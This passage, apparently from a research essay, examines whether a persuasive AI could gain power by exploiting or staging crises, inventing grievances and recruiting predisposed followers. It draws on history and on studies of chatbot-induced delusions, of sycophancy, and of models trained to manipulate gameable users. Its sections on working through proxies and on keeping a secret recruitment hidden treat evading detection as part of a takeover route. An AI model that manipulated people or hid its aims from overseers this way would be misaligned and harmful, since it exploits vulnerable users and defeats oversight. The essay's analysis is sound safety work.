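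Nearly everything Moffitt and Hay describe is communication, which a superhuman persuader would be good at. It would also have a lot of material, because every country has strikes, scandals and shortages in most years. If the AI could make one failure look like a crisis every year in each of its 30 countries, it would have 150 crises in five years instead of about three. Even if its chance of exploiting each one were only 1 in 2,600, together they would add as much to its overall chances as the banking crises do at the 2 percent rate.

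But the performance of a crisis has to start from real events. There really was rubbish in the streets of London, and there were picket lines outside hospitals. Listeners who check what they hear against their own experience, as Mercier says people do, would be harder to convince if their bins had been emptied and their hospitals were open. The people who told the story in 1979 also had mass-circulation newspapers and one of the country's two main parties on their side. An AI without such allies would have to compete with other accounts of the same events, including the government's assurance that things were under control. The crisis Hay describes also led to a change of government at a regular election, a much smaller upheaval than the collapse of the political order that the Nazis exploited.

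### Staging an incident or causing real damage

Inventing the event itself takes more than communication. On the evening of 31 August 1939, SS men posing as Polish insurgents seized a radio station at Gleiwitz, a German town near the Polish border, and broadcast a short message in Polish. They left behind the body of Franciszek Honiok, a local man known for his Polish sympathies, whom the police had arrested the day before. The Nazi press presented this and other staged incidents as Polish aggression, and Germany invaded Poland the next morning.

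The operation needed a disciplined armed unit, a police force that could supply a victim, and control of the newspapers and radio so that nobody in Germany could publicly question the story. Hitler had all of these because he had been in power for six years. He had already decided to invade, so the incident did not cause the war. It gave him a pretext, which few people abroad believed. Gleiwitz is therefore a poor model for someone who has not yet gained power.

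An AI could fake some of this more easily, by producing a convincing recording of an attack that never took place, without any SS men or a body. But it could not stop reporters from visiting the site, and in a country with a free press the recording might do more to discredit the proxies who spread it than to start a panic. An AI able to break into computer systems could cause a real blackout or shut down a payment network, and reporters who investigated would find that the crisis was real. That would be a serious danger, but it would come from the AI's ability to do damage, so it would give little support to the claim that persuasion alone is enough.

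*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* also relies on Lenin here, describing much of Leninism as advice on unsettling a stable society. Lenin's own expectations are a useful test. On 22 January 1917, while in exile in Zurich, he lectured young Swiss workers on the failed Russian revolution of 1905. He told them that Europe was heading for revolution, but that his own generation "may not live to see the decisive battles". The tsar abdicated less than eight weeks later, after strikes, bread protests and a mutiny in the capital.

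By the time the Russian monarchy fell in 1917, Lenin had spent more than twenty years on revolutionary work, but he neither caused the crisis nor saw how close it was. The war had done far more than Bolshevik propaganda to bring down the monarchy. Lenin could return to Russia only after the German government, which hoped he would take Russia out of the war, let him cross Germany by train. His case supports the argument that an AI could wait for a crisis, but gives little support to the argument that it could bring one about.

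Lenin's example does suggest that an AI could make an existing crisis worse. Between April and November 1917, the Bolsheviks campaigned against the new government and the war, and won over many of the soldiers on whom that government depended. They had done little to bring down the monarchy, but they were part of the reason the next government fell. An AI might do the same in a country whose institutions were already failing. But Lenin succeeded, and any estimate of how well waiting works should also count the much less famous revolutionaries who prepared just as patiently and never got their war.

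### Whether AI will supply the crisis

Crises might also arise without anyone engineering them. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* predicts that the spread of AI will unsettle people about as much as the upheavals of the early twentieth century did, with unemployment as one likely reason. If so, the historical rate of banking crises underestimates how often crises will occur in the coming decades, and they could hit many countries at once.

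The labour figures so far give this only limited support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that AI had not displaced workers on a wide scale, but that among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. A year earlier, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), they had reported a relative decline of 13 percent, so the gap seems to be widening.

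A gap of this kind is a difference between two groups of workers. It does not mean that 19 percent of young people are out of work, since some who would have become programmers may have found other jobs. Part of the gap may also have causes other than AI, such as higher interest rates and a fall in hiring at technology companies after the pandemic. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of Danish workers to official employment records and found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours in any of the eleven occupations they studied. Their data predate the most capable systems, so they are better evidence of how slowly employers reacted at first than of what will happen next.

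Germany had about six million registered unemployed in early 1932, and no present figure is close to that. But a slump can build up in under three years. German unemployment was well under two million in the summer of 1929.

Even mass unemployment might not produce a crisis that a demagogue can use. Far-right parties have tended to gain votes after financial crises, but people who lose their jobs often withdraw from politics altogether. *Marienthal* (1933), a study by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel of an Austrian village whose only factory had closed, describes resignation more than revolt. The villagers had more free time, but they borrowed fewer library books and took less part in political life. The speed of the change probably matters too. If AI eliminates jobs one occupation at a time over twenty years, many people will suffer, but the whole population won't come to doubt the existing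 order at once.

AI would also be the obvious culprit in this crisis. People who had lost their jobs to AI would be more likely to support a politician who promised to shut it down than a movement they knew an AI was leading. An AI could try to get round this by working through a proxy who campaigned against AI in public. But the movement's members would turn on the AI if they found out, and the proxy would be under constant pressure to keep his promise to shut AI down.

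## The view that an AI could create grievances

An AI that could neither find nor cause a crisis might still try to give people something to be angry about. McCarthy and Zald suggested in 1977 that "issue entrepreneurs" can define, create and manipulate grievances. The term seems to describe people who build support for a cause much as a founder builds demand for a product. If human organizers can do this, a superhuman persuader should be able to do it better, and it would not need to find existing grievances.

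McCarthy and Zald's example is the campaign for Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme for older people. The bill was already before Congress, and the American Medical Association had claimed that the elderly were not complaining about their care, when a lobbying group created by the trade union federation AFL-CIO organized older people to demand Medicare. McCarthy and Zald accept that the elderly needed money for medical care, so the organizers created only the public demand.

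### Four meanings of "create"

A persuader can supply a whole grievance or only the part that is missing. Suppose a town has a chemical works:

| What the persuader does | What is already there | What the persuader adds |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a wrong | Clean water | The false belief that the works has poisoned it |
| Assigns blame | Unexplained illness | The belief, true or false, that the works caused it |
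| Makes a known wrong salient | Pollution that residents know about but seldom discuss | Attention |
| Reveals a hidden wrong | Pollution that nobody has noticed | Test results |

Inventing a wrong takes the most persuasive skill, because anyone who checks the story will contradict it. Revealing a real but hidden wrong may take little eloquence, but someone has to find it first. An AI that could read every court filing, company report and planning record in a country would probably find many. Reporters who investigated them would confirm the AI's claims, so an AI trying to cause anger would not always need to lie.

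### Inventing a wrong

In August 1983 a mother in Manhattan Beach, California, told the police that a teacher at the McMartin preschool had molested her son. The police wrote to about 200 families, naming the suspect and asking parents to question their children about particular sexual acts. Therapists then interviewed several hundred children, often with leading questions, and some children described secret tunnels, animal killings and satanic rites. Prosecutors charged seven people. The case ended in 1990 without a conviction.

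Similar accusations spread across the United States and Britain in what became known as the Satanic ritual abuse panic. Kenneth Lanning, the FBI agent who advised police forces on such cases, reported in 1992 that he knew of no good evidence for the murderous cults the accusers described. The anthropologist Jean La Fontaine studied 84 British cases for the government and found three in which abusers had used rituals, none of them satanic.

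People made sacrifices for this belief and did greater harm to others. McMartin parents dug up the ground next to the school to look for the tunnels. In Texas, Dan and Fran Keller, who ran a day care centre, spent 21 years in prison. So people can form a grievance over a wrong that never happened, with supposed victims and culprits and a demand for justice.

The accusers, however, built on existing fears and beliefs. Americans had recently learned that child sexual abuse was much more common than most had thought, and more mothers were leaving young children with strangers while they worked. Many evangelical Christians already believed that Satan acted through people. The persuasion was also slow and personal, and came from police officers and therapists whom parents trusted. An AI could imitate the repeated interviews more easily than it could acquire the authority of a police letter. Innocent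 people went to prison because of the panic, but no leader or party used it to gain power.

### Arguing people into a conspiracy theory

A conspiracy theory is close to a ready-made grievance because it includes both a wrong and a culprit. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, tested whether an AI could persuade people to believe one. They used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model well behind the best current systems.

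American participants each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each one to a text conversation in which the AI argued either for or against the theory. Participants could send up to ten messages and afterwards rated the theory again.

The researchers ran three studies with 2,724 people in all. In two of them, the instructions allowed the AI to lie.

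| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Average change when the AI argued for the theory | Average change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to lie | 1,092 | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard model, free to lie | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard model, told to use only true claims | 818 | +4.8 | −11.2 |

OpenAI's standard safeguards made almost no difference. When the AI was free to lie, it was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it, so truth gave it no advantage on average. These figures are changes from before the conversation to after it, without a control group that talked about something else, so they are not directly comparable with the effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured. The two kinds of conversation can still be soundly compared with each other, because participants were randomly assigned to them. In the first study, the two groups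 moved about 26 points apart.

The AI made fewer firm believers than firm disbelievers, a difference that is not visible in the averages but would matter to anyone looking for recruits. In the first study, 16 percent of the people whom the AI argued out of a theory moved by 40 points or more, for example from 50 to 10. Among those it argued into one, the share was 8 percent, or 7 percent in a revised version of the paper. Many people were left thinking that the theory might have something in it. Even so, 7 percent of a million conversations would be 70,000 people, although their new beliefs would concern whichever theories they had happened to choose.

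When the AI argued for one conspiracy theory, participants also came to believe slightly more in others that the conversation had not covered, and when it argued against one, they believed less in the others. Costello and colleagues measured this with a 15-item questionnaire about general conspiracist beliefs. If the effect lasts, a persuader could begin with a theory someone half believes and move on to less familiar ones. Participants also trusted AI more after either kind of conversation, especially when it had argued for the conspiracy.

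The researchers then tested whether the new beliefs could be reversed. When the AI had argued for a theory, they told participants that it had misled them, then gave them a second conversation in which an AI corrected the false claims one by one. In the first study, belief fell by 17.7 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. That is encouraging, but the correction came within minutes, from an AI that had the full transcript. It also came after the experimenters had admitted the deception, which a persuader outside a laboratory would not do. The experiment does not show how long the beliefs would have lasted without a correction.

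Telling the AI to use only true claims weakened it in two ways. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a conspiracy theory, it did not really try, and it often ended up arguing the opposite. When it did try, it was much less effective than before. But it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. In all three studies, belief rose by 8 to 13 points even in the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims. Fact-checkers would have trouble with such a persuader. An AI trying to create a grievance would also have no reason to limit itself to true claims.

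The participants chose theories that they already knew and thought might be true. The assassination of President Kennedy was a common choice. The experiment therefore shows that an AI can push hesitant people towards an existing story, but not that it can make them accept an invented one about a wrong that was never done to them.

### Assigning blame for a real hardship

Sociologists who study how movements interpret events use the term "diagnostic framing", which *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) defines as identifying a problem and deciding who or what is to blame. A movement must also propose a remedy and give people a reason to act. Benford and Snow also distinguish getting people to agree from getting them to act, which they describe as moving people "from the balcony to the barricades".

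Germany after 1918 shows how powerful a false explanation can be. On 29 September 1918 General Erich Ludendorff, who directed the German war effort with Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, told the Kaiser that the army needed an armistice at once. He wanted the civilian parties to take over the government and, with it, responsibility for the defeat. A civilian politician, Matthias Erzberger, signed the armistice in November. A year later, Hindenburg told a parliamentary committee that an English general had rightly said the army had been stabbed in the back. Nationalists blamed socialists, Jews and the politicians who had made peace, and in August 1921 two former officers murdered Erzberger.

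Germans already knew that they had lost the war and two million soldiers. The generals gave them someone to blame, and circumstances made the story easy to believe. German troops were still on foreign soil when the fighting stopped, official reports had been confident until shortly before, and Hindenburg was the most admired man in the country. Hitler inherited the stab-in-the-back myth from the generals.

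The myth therefore counts both for and against the structural view. Hitler did not create this grievance, but other people created an important part of it by persuasion. To do the same, an AI would need someone as trusted as Hindenburg, or some other source of trust. The myth also fed a mass movement for more than a decade, which the Satanic panic never did. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but we would expect this difference if blame is easier to create than hardship.

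Blame can be hard to assign even when people agree that something is wrong. According to Benford and Snow, American peace groups in the 1980s quarrelled over whether the nuclear threat came mainly from moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, the United States or the Soviet Union. Dutch farmers in another study blamed the European Union for their difficulties but directed their anger at the Dutch government or at politics in general. The choice of culprit also narrows the choice of remedy. A persuader who convinced the farmers that the European Union was responsible could more easily interest them in leaving it than in changing the Dutch cabinet.

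Polletta and Chen (2011), reviewing research on framing, report that a successful frame should have a clear "we" who suffer the injustice and an obvious "they" who are responsible. An AI that persuaded people one at a time would win the most agreement by giving each listener the most believable culprit, but this might not produce a common enemy. Suppose it could persuade 10 percent of a town to blame the landlords, another 10 percent to blame the council and another 10 percent to blame immigrants. If it named only the council, it might convince 18 percent of the town. That smaller total would be more useful for a march on the town hall because everyone in it would blame the council.

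An AI could accept this loss and still vary its arguments, giving different people different reasons to blame the council. But Benford and Snow also stress that people work out the frames behind collective action together, and that these frames are more than a sum of individual opinions. An AI that persuaded a million people in private conversations might leave them with the same opinion but unaware that anyone else shared it, unless it also brought them into contact.

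### Drawing attention to a known wrong

People who know about a wrong, and know whom to blame, may still give it little thought. King, Schneer and White measured how much news coverage can change this in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017). They recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiments. In each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to publish articles on a subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration, jobs or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected the news to be similar, then randomly chose one for the articles. They ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016.

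On the first day after publication, the number of Twitter posts about the policy area rose by 19.4 percent. Over the week, the articles led to 13,166 additional posts, equal to 62.7 percent of an average day's total. The outlets published only about three extra articles per experiment, so each article produced roughly 4,500 posts. More people joined the discussion, including Democrats and Republicans in similar proportions. The balance of opinion in the posts moved 2.3 percentage points toward the views in the articles.

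This is a large effect for a few small publications, but it disappeared by the sixth day and was only about a hundredth the size of Twitter's reaction to a new episode of the television drama *Scandal*. A persuader who relied on attention would have to keep renewing it. An AI could easily write more articles but would have trouble finding readers. The outlets in the experiment already had readers, and their journalists had chosen subjects they considered newsworthy, so the results do not show that anyone can make the public care about an arbitrary complaint. People can also post about an issue without feeling that anyone has wronged them.

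### Revealing something true

In Argentina, learning a single fact changed some people's political views. *Biased perceptions of income distribution and preferences for redistribution* (Cruces, Perez-Truglia and Tetaz, 2013) reports a survey of 1,100 households in Greater Buenos Aires. Interviewers told people that the country had 10 million households and asked how many had a lower income than theirs. Only about 15 percent placed themselves in the correct tenth of the income distribution. On average, the poorest fifth placed themselves about three tenths too high, and the richest fifth almost as far too low.

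A likely reason is that people judge the whole country by the people they know. Someone with a modest income in a poor neighbourhood is better off than most of the neighbours and may conclude that they are better off than most of the country too. Cruces and colleagues found that people's rank within their locality predicted where they placed themselves nationally, even after allowing for their actual income. The link was weaker among people with friends from all social classes.

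The interviewers then told a randomly chosen group their true rank and asked everyone about policies to redistribute income. Among people who had overestimated their rank, those who were told the truth wanted more redistribution than those who were not. People who learned that they were richer than they had thought did not change their views.

An AI could make a similar correction for each person, comparing their wages with their colleagues' or their rent with their neighbors'. Only unwelcome news had an effect, so the AI could target people who would be disappointed. About 30 percent of this sample had placed themselves too high. But a low income is not in itself a wrong, and the interviewers had not blamed anyone for it. People who learned that they were poorer than they thought may only have realized that they would gain from redistribution. A persuader would still have to convince them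 that someone had treated them unfairly to create a grievance.

### From belief to felt injury

The main objection to this view is that people can be convinced they have been wronged without becoming willing to make sacrifices over it. In nearly every Gallup poll on the subject since 1963, most Americans have said that Kennedy's assassin did not act alone. If they are right, conspirators murdered a president and escaped justice. That would be a grave political wrong, yet most people who believe it happened have done nothing about it.

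Costello and colleagues illustrate their experiment with a participant whose confidence that the government controls behaviour by spraying chemicals from aircraft rose from 49 to 99. By the end, this person was writing that "everyone needs to stand up and help with change". That sounds like a grievance, but typing it took little effort, and it comes from a single conversation that the researchers selected. In a fourth study, which they added in the revised version, belief rose again but participants' willingness to post about the theory barely did.

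A more alarming story does not necessarily move people to act. Benford and Snow write that anti-nuclear activists who stressed the severity and urgency of the threat weakened their own sense that they could do anything about it. The activists compensated by appealing to duty. Even sincere anger may not lead to action, because a movement's gains usually go to everyone, including those who stayed at home. McCarthy and Zald take this point from the economist Mancur Olson, who concluded that few people will make the necessary sacrifices on their own.

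Defenders of the AI argument can reply that the persuader does not need to create the injury. Any large country contains people who have lost a job, a home or a relative, and many of them blame bad luck or themselves. They already feel the harm, so drawing attention to it and naming a culprit may be enough, as with the stab-in-the-back myth. Even the McMartin parents fit this reply to some extent, because they already cared about the alleged victims, who were their own children.

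On this reply, the AI's prospects depend on why a country lacks grievance. Suppose again that an AI in calm times has a grievance score of only 0.2. If the score is low because few people suffer serious hardship, a better account of who is to blame will not raise it much. If many people suffer but few blame anyone, conversation could raise it quickly. Part of the structural view therefore still holds, because a persuader can supply blame and attention but hardship has to come from elsewhere.

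An experiment could test the objection against the reply by varying hardship and blame separately. Researchers would pay people £6 for an online task but cut the payment to £3 for a random half, under a rule that a real supervisor had chosen. Some people whose pay was cut would then talk to an AI about an unrelated subject, and others to one that explained who had cut their pay. Some people who received full pay would talk to an AI that falsely told them the supervisor had cheated them out of a bonus. Afterwards, everyone could give up £1 to support a joint complaint, which would succeed only if enough others paid too.

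The share who paid would show which account was right. The percentages here are illustrative:

| If this is true | Full pay, false story | Real cut, unrelated chat | Real cut, culprit named |
|---|---|---|---|
| New beliefs do not make people bear costs | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Blame is enough where there is hardship | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Hardship is enough without help from a persuader | 5% | 20% | 20% |
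| An AI can create a grievance from nothing | 20% | 5% | 20% |

The researchers would also have to ask people what they believed. If the false story convinced nobody, a low figure for the group that heard it would mean only that the AI had failed to persuade them. A fourth group could discuss the pay cut with an AI that blamed no one, which would separate the effect of attention from the effect of blame.

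With about 75 people in each group, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a jump from 5 to 20 percent. Detecting a rise from 5 to 8 percent would take more than 1,000 in each, and even a rise that small could matter if an AI talked to millions of people. Losing £3 is also very different from losing a job. Researchers could repeat the conversations with people who had recently been made redundant or evicted, and ask them for an evening of their time instead of a pound, but they could not assign those hardships at random.

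## The view that an AI could find the people already inclined to follow it

An AI that cannot cause hardship could still look for people who already suffer from it. A demagogue gives the same speech to everyone in the hall, so he needs a grievance that many of them share. An AI in millions of private conversations could talk to one person about an eviction, to another about loneliness, and to a third about a feeling that the world is about to change greatly. These people would not need to share a grievance, and some might not have one.

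People who make this reply agree with the structural view that a persuader needs predisposed people and cannot produce them just by talking. They deny only that the predisposition must be common, or that all the followers must have the same one.

Suppose that each of fifty beliefs or needs would make a person open to some appeal, and that each occurs independently in one person in a thousand. In a country of 60 million, a speaker who built a message on one of them would have 60,000 potential followers. An AI that could appeal to all fifty would have about 2.9 million, roughly twice the membership of the Nazi party in 1932. This comparison makes the AI look more powerful than it would be, because the party's members had all knowingly joined the same movement.

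Hitler's early audiences in Munich were predisposed to his message too, but he could draw only on people who lived near enough to come. A predisposition shared by one person in a thousand would have brought him at most 600 listeners in a city of 600,000, about the size of Munich at the time. An AI could reach such people wherever they live, so rare predispositions would be more useful to it than they were to him.

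### People who came to believe a chatbot

Some of the best evidence that unusually susceptible people exist comes from psychiatry. Journalists and clinicians have described users who developed or deepened delusions, fixed beliefs that contrary evidence does not change, during long conversations with chatbots. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) reviews the research, including a synthesis of 20 cases from media reports. The recurring themes were spiritual awakening, a sentient AI and romantic attachment. Few of these are grievances. The users seem to have wanted meaning, company or a sense of their own importance, which suggests that a persuader need not look for followers only among angry people.

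In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers had a language model label the messages and compared a sample of its labels with their own. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent of theirs. More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

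One of these users tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions. Another came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to be killed. This user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Unlike most people who accept a conspiracy theory, some in this group let their new beliefs take over their lives.

Moore and colleagues recruited people who already thought a chatbot had harmed them, and excluded logs with no sign of delusions. Their study therefore describes what happens in conversations that involve delusions, but it cannot show how common these conversations are or whether the chatbot caused the delusions. A person may start spending whole nights online because they are already becoming ill.

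Augustin and colleagues distinguish between two effects a chatbot may have: amplifying an illness that someone already has, and acting as a catalyst that brings on new symptoms in someone who was previously healthy. If chatbots only amplify, an AI's potential following is mostly limited to people who are already ill. There is some evidence for catalysis, such as a media report about a 47-year-old man with no history of mental illness who had spent over 300 hours talking to a chatbot. In the first published clinical case of new-onset psychosis associated with AI, the patient relapsed after both stopping antipsychotic medication and returning to the chatbot, so the relapse does not show which change was responsible.

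Other clinicians describe a mixture of causes. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to make things up. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, describes a man who tried to make sense of a psychedelic experience with a chatbot, which recast his symptoms as part of a spiritual awakening. The drug, a manic episode and the flattering chatbot all contributed, and no one can say how the chatbot would have affected him without the other two.

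### "Parasitic" AI

Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes a wider group of users, most of whom were not psychotic. Lopez searched hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands, mostly on Reddit, for people who believed they had "awakened" an AI. The AI usually presented itself as a conscious being with a name and repeatedly used spirals as a symbol of unity and self-awareness. Lopez calls these characters Spiral Personas. She found almost none before January 2025 and a sudden increase in April, mainly among users of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

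The typical user Lopez describes had an ordinary posting history, which gave way within weeks to posts about the AI or written by it. The user and the persona then took up a project, such as publishing prompts designed to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, running forums where personas exchanged messages, or campaigning for AI rights. Lopez thinks most of these users were not the sort of people to start such a project on their own. She calls a persona parasitic if it harms the user while getting itself copied. As with biological parasites, this requires no intention.

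These users resemble followers more than most of the people in the clinical reports do, because they spent weeks working on behalf of an AI. But Lopez had recorded only 115 cases, and her estimate of the total, from about 2,000 to tens of thousands, is a guess. Her search also missed people who met a persona and lost interest. In an earlier version of her post, she called most cases "clearly" parasitic, and a commenter objected that she had given no data to support this. She now writes that most cases seem parasitic to her. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up post, notes that discussion of the idea has been mostly descriptive and asks what the comparison with parasites would predict.

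Another commenter thought "misguided altruism" was a better description. A user who believes an AI is sentient and in danger may see posting its manifesto as helping someone in trouble. Lopez accepted that altruism played a part but thought the AI had also inflated users' sense of their own importance. If either of them is right, a persuader could find willing helpers among people with no grievance.

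Lopez's account also gives some reason to doubt that an AI would need a different appeal for each person. Users with very different backgrounds ended up with much the same mystical vocabulary, and some were upset to discover that other people had the insights they thought were theirs alone. An AI's followers might therefore have more in common after talking to it than before. Lopez is unsure whether the users shared a coherent ideology or only a set of themes.

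### How many people show such signs

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07 percent of active users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 percent showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Augustin and colleagues put the number of weekly users at over 800 million, so these shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. A user can be in both groups, so the combined total could be from about 1.2 million to 1.76 million.

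The yearly number would be higher if different people show signs in different weeks. OpenAI also warns that its estimates may change substantially, because small differences in how it measures such rare conversations greatly affect the result.

The estimates do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. The World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300, while 0.07 percent is about one in 1,400. The figures are not directly comparable, because someone with schizophrenia may be well in a given week or may never mention their symptoms to a chatbot. But with 800 million users, OpenAI would expect many to be in a psychotic or manic state even if ChatGPT had no effect on them.

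**Neither figure measures whether people would obey an AI.** In an example OpenAI published, a user believes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. There is no reason to suppose that someone so frightened would take instructions from a chatbot, and they might easily come to suspect it too. Delusions may even make a person harder to lead, because argument does not change a fixed belief. A sycophantic chatbot avoids this difficulty by going along with whatever the user believes, but a persuader with its own aims would sometimes have to disagree.

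Emotional attachment seems more relevant to whether people would follow an AI, since people do favours for those they are fond of. OpenAI's estimate doesn't show what attached users would do for ChatGPT if it asked. It also doesn't distinguish a lonely person who likes to chat in the evenings from one who would give up a job at ChatGPT's request.

### Whether training could produce targeting

A chatbot might learn to single out vulnerable people without anyone planning it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to win approval from simulated users, much as a company might train a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and another language model rated the chatbot's reply as the user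 would. "Gameable" users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them, while the rest preferred sound advice.

Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could identify the gameable users from their background descriptions, many of which portrayed them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Removing the statement that they were gullible did not eliminate the effect. Since the two groups rewarded opposite replies, the chatbot could earn the highest overall rating only by treating them differently.

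The harm was also hard to detect because so few users were affected. This chatbot scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues found that mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the behaviour, even when these examples made up as much as 75 percent of the data.

These results are from 2024, and the largest model in the study had 27 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems have. The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the vulnerability into their descriptions. The therapy chatbot also encouraged users to do what they already wanted, which is easier than enlisting them in someone else's cause.

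Later researchers have worked with real conversations. *DelusionEval* (2026) gave current chatbots parts of transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, in which a user and a chatbot build up a false belief together over many messages. The newer models' replies still showed behaviours associated with such spirals. Augustin and colleagues also describe an analysis by Sharma and others of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. When Claude's replies risked distorting a user's view of reality, they did so mainly by agreeing with the user.

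Research on real transcripts thus supports the worry that chatbots respond badly to vulnerable people. But the logs that Moore and colleagues studied and the tests in *DelusionEval* all come from people who reported harm, so we cannot tell from them whether the same models behave better with everyone else. The most troubling result in Williams and colleagues' experiment was that models did treat vulnerable people worse than others, and an AI looking for followers would need to be selective in the same way.

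### How much tailoring adds

In the largest experiment on AI persuasion, tailoring a message to the individual made little difference to how persuasive it was. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk with one of 19 language models. Each model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues.

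Some of the models received personal information. In the simplest version, this was the participant's initial rating of the position and their written explanation of it. More elaborate versions also used nine details such as age, gender and party, and trained the models on them. The researchers compared the benefit with that of other changes:

| Change | Percentage points added |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |
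| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence, compared with simply being persuasive | 2.29 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of several replies (open models only) | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.50 |

None of the personalization methods added more than one point. Instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out their experiences, did worse than the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. On this evidence, a persuader would benefit more from knowing the subject well than from learning about the listener.

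A smaller experiment suggests that personal information matters more. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, in which 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had a 64.4 percent success rate, and its odds of persuading were 81.2 percent higher than those of a human without such information. But this comparison varies both the debater and the information, so the whole difference can't be attributed to personalization. The *Science* study is better evidence of how much personalization adds, because it compared AI persuaders with and without personal information and had about 85 times as many participants.

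Yet the *Science* study tested only some of the assumptions behind this reply to the structural view. The models had to argue about the issue the researchers assigned. They could not switch from taxes to housing when a participant cared much more about housing, and they could not choose whom to talk to. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, participants chose their own conspiracy theories, but the researchers did not assign anyone a different theory for comparison. A fair test would let the AI choose the subject for some participants and not for others.

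The *Science* study also casts some doubt on the idea that persuaders need people who already lean their way. The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive conditions would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, but by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Part of the reason must be that someone who starts at 20 on a 100-point scale has more room to move up than someone who starts at 80. A person who moves from 20 to 46 has changed their view a lot but still would not join anything.

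Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people outside a survey would sit through a long, fact-filled political conversation with an AI. In *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025), the disinformation researcher Ethan Porter expects it will be very hard to get people to engage with such chatbots at all. This is probably true of the average voter. But the 19 people whom Moore and colleagues studied, none of whom were paid to chat, exchanged an average of about 20,600 messages each with their chatbots, counting both sides. Predisposed people may therefore matter to a persuader mainly because they keep talking to it.

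### Finding one person in a thousand

If predisposed people are rare, even an accurate method of recognizing them will mostly pick out the wrong people. Suppose one person in 1,000 is predisposed to a particular appeal, and an AI flags 80 percent of those who are predisposed but also 1 percent of those who are not. Among a million people, it flags 800 of the 1,000 who are predisposed and 9,990 of the 999,000 who are not. Only 7.4 percent of the 10,790 people it flags are predisposed.

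OpenAI makes the same point about its own figures. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The results depend heavily on how common the predisposition is:

| Share of people predisposed | Correctly flagged, per million | Wrongly flagged, per million | Share of flagged people who are predisposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 80,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
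| 1 in 100 | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |

The top row is closest to a demagogue's situation in bad times. When a grievance is widespread, a speaker hardly needs to know who has it, so screening adds little. Screening helps more when predispositions are rare. If one person in 1,000 is predisposed, someone the AI flags is 74 times as likely to be predisposed as someone chosen at random, though about nine in ten of the people it flags still won't be.

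These mistakes matter less if the appeal is open than if it is secret. A church that posts leaflets through every door loses very little when most people throw them away, and an AI with a public message could likewise accept 9,990 failures. It might not need to screen anyone, because interested people would come forward themselves, as users did when they tried prompts they had found on Reddit. But journalists, governments and AI companies can also see an open appeal.

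A secret appeal is different because anyone who receives it by mistake may report it. If only one in 1,000 of the 9,990 wrongly flagged people did so, the AI should expect about ten reports, and the chance of none would be less than one in 20,000. Some of the people it correctly identified might report it too. Approaching fewer people would make exposure less likely but would also bring in fewer followers, so the AI could not easily recruit large numbers and stay hidden.

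### What scattered followers could do

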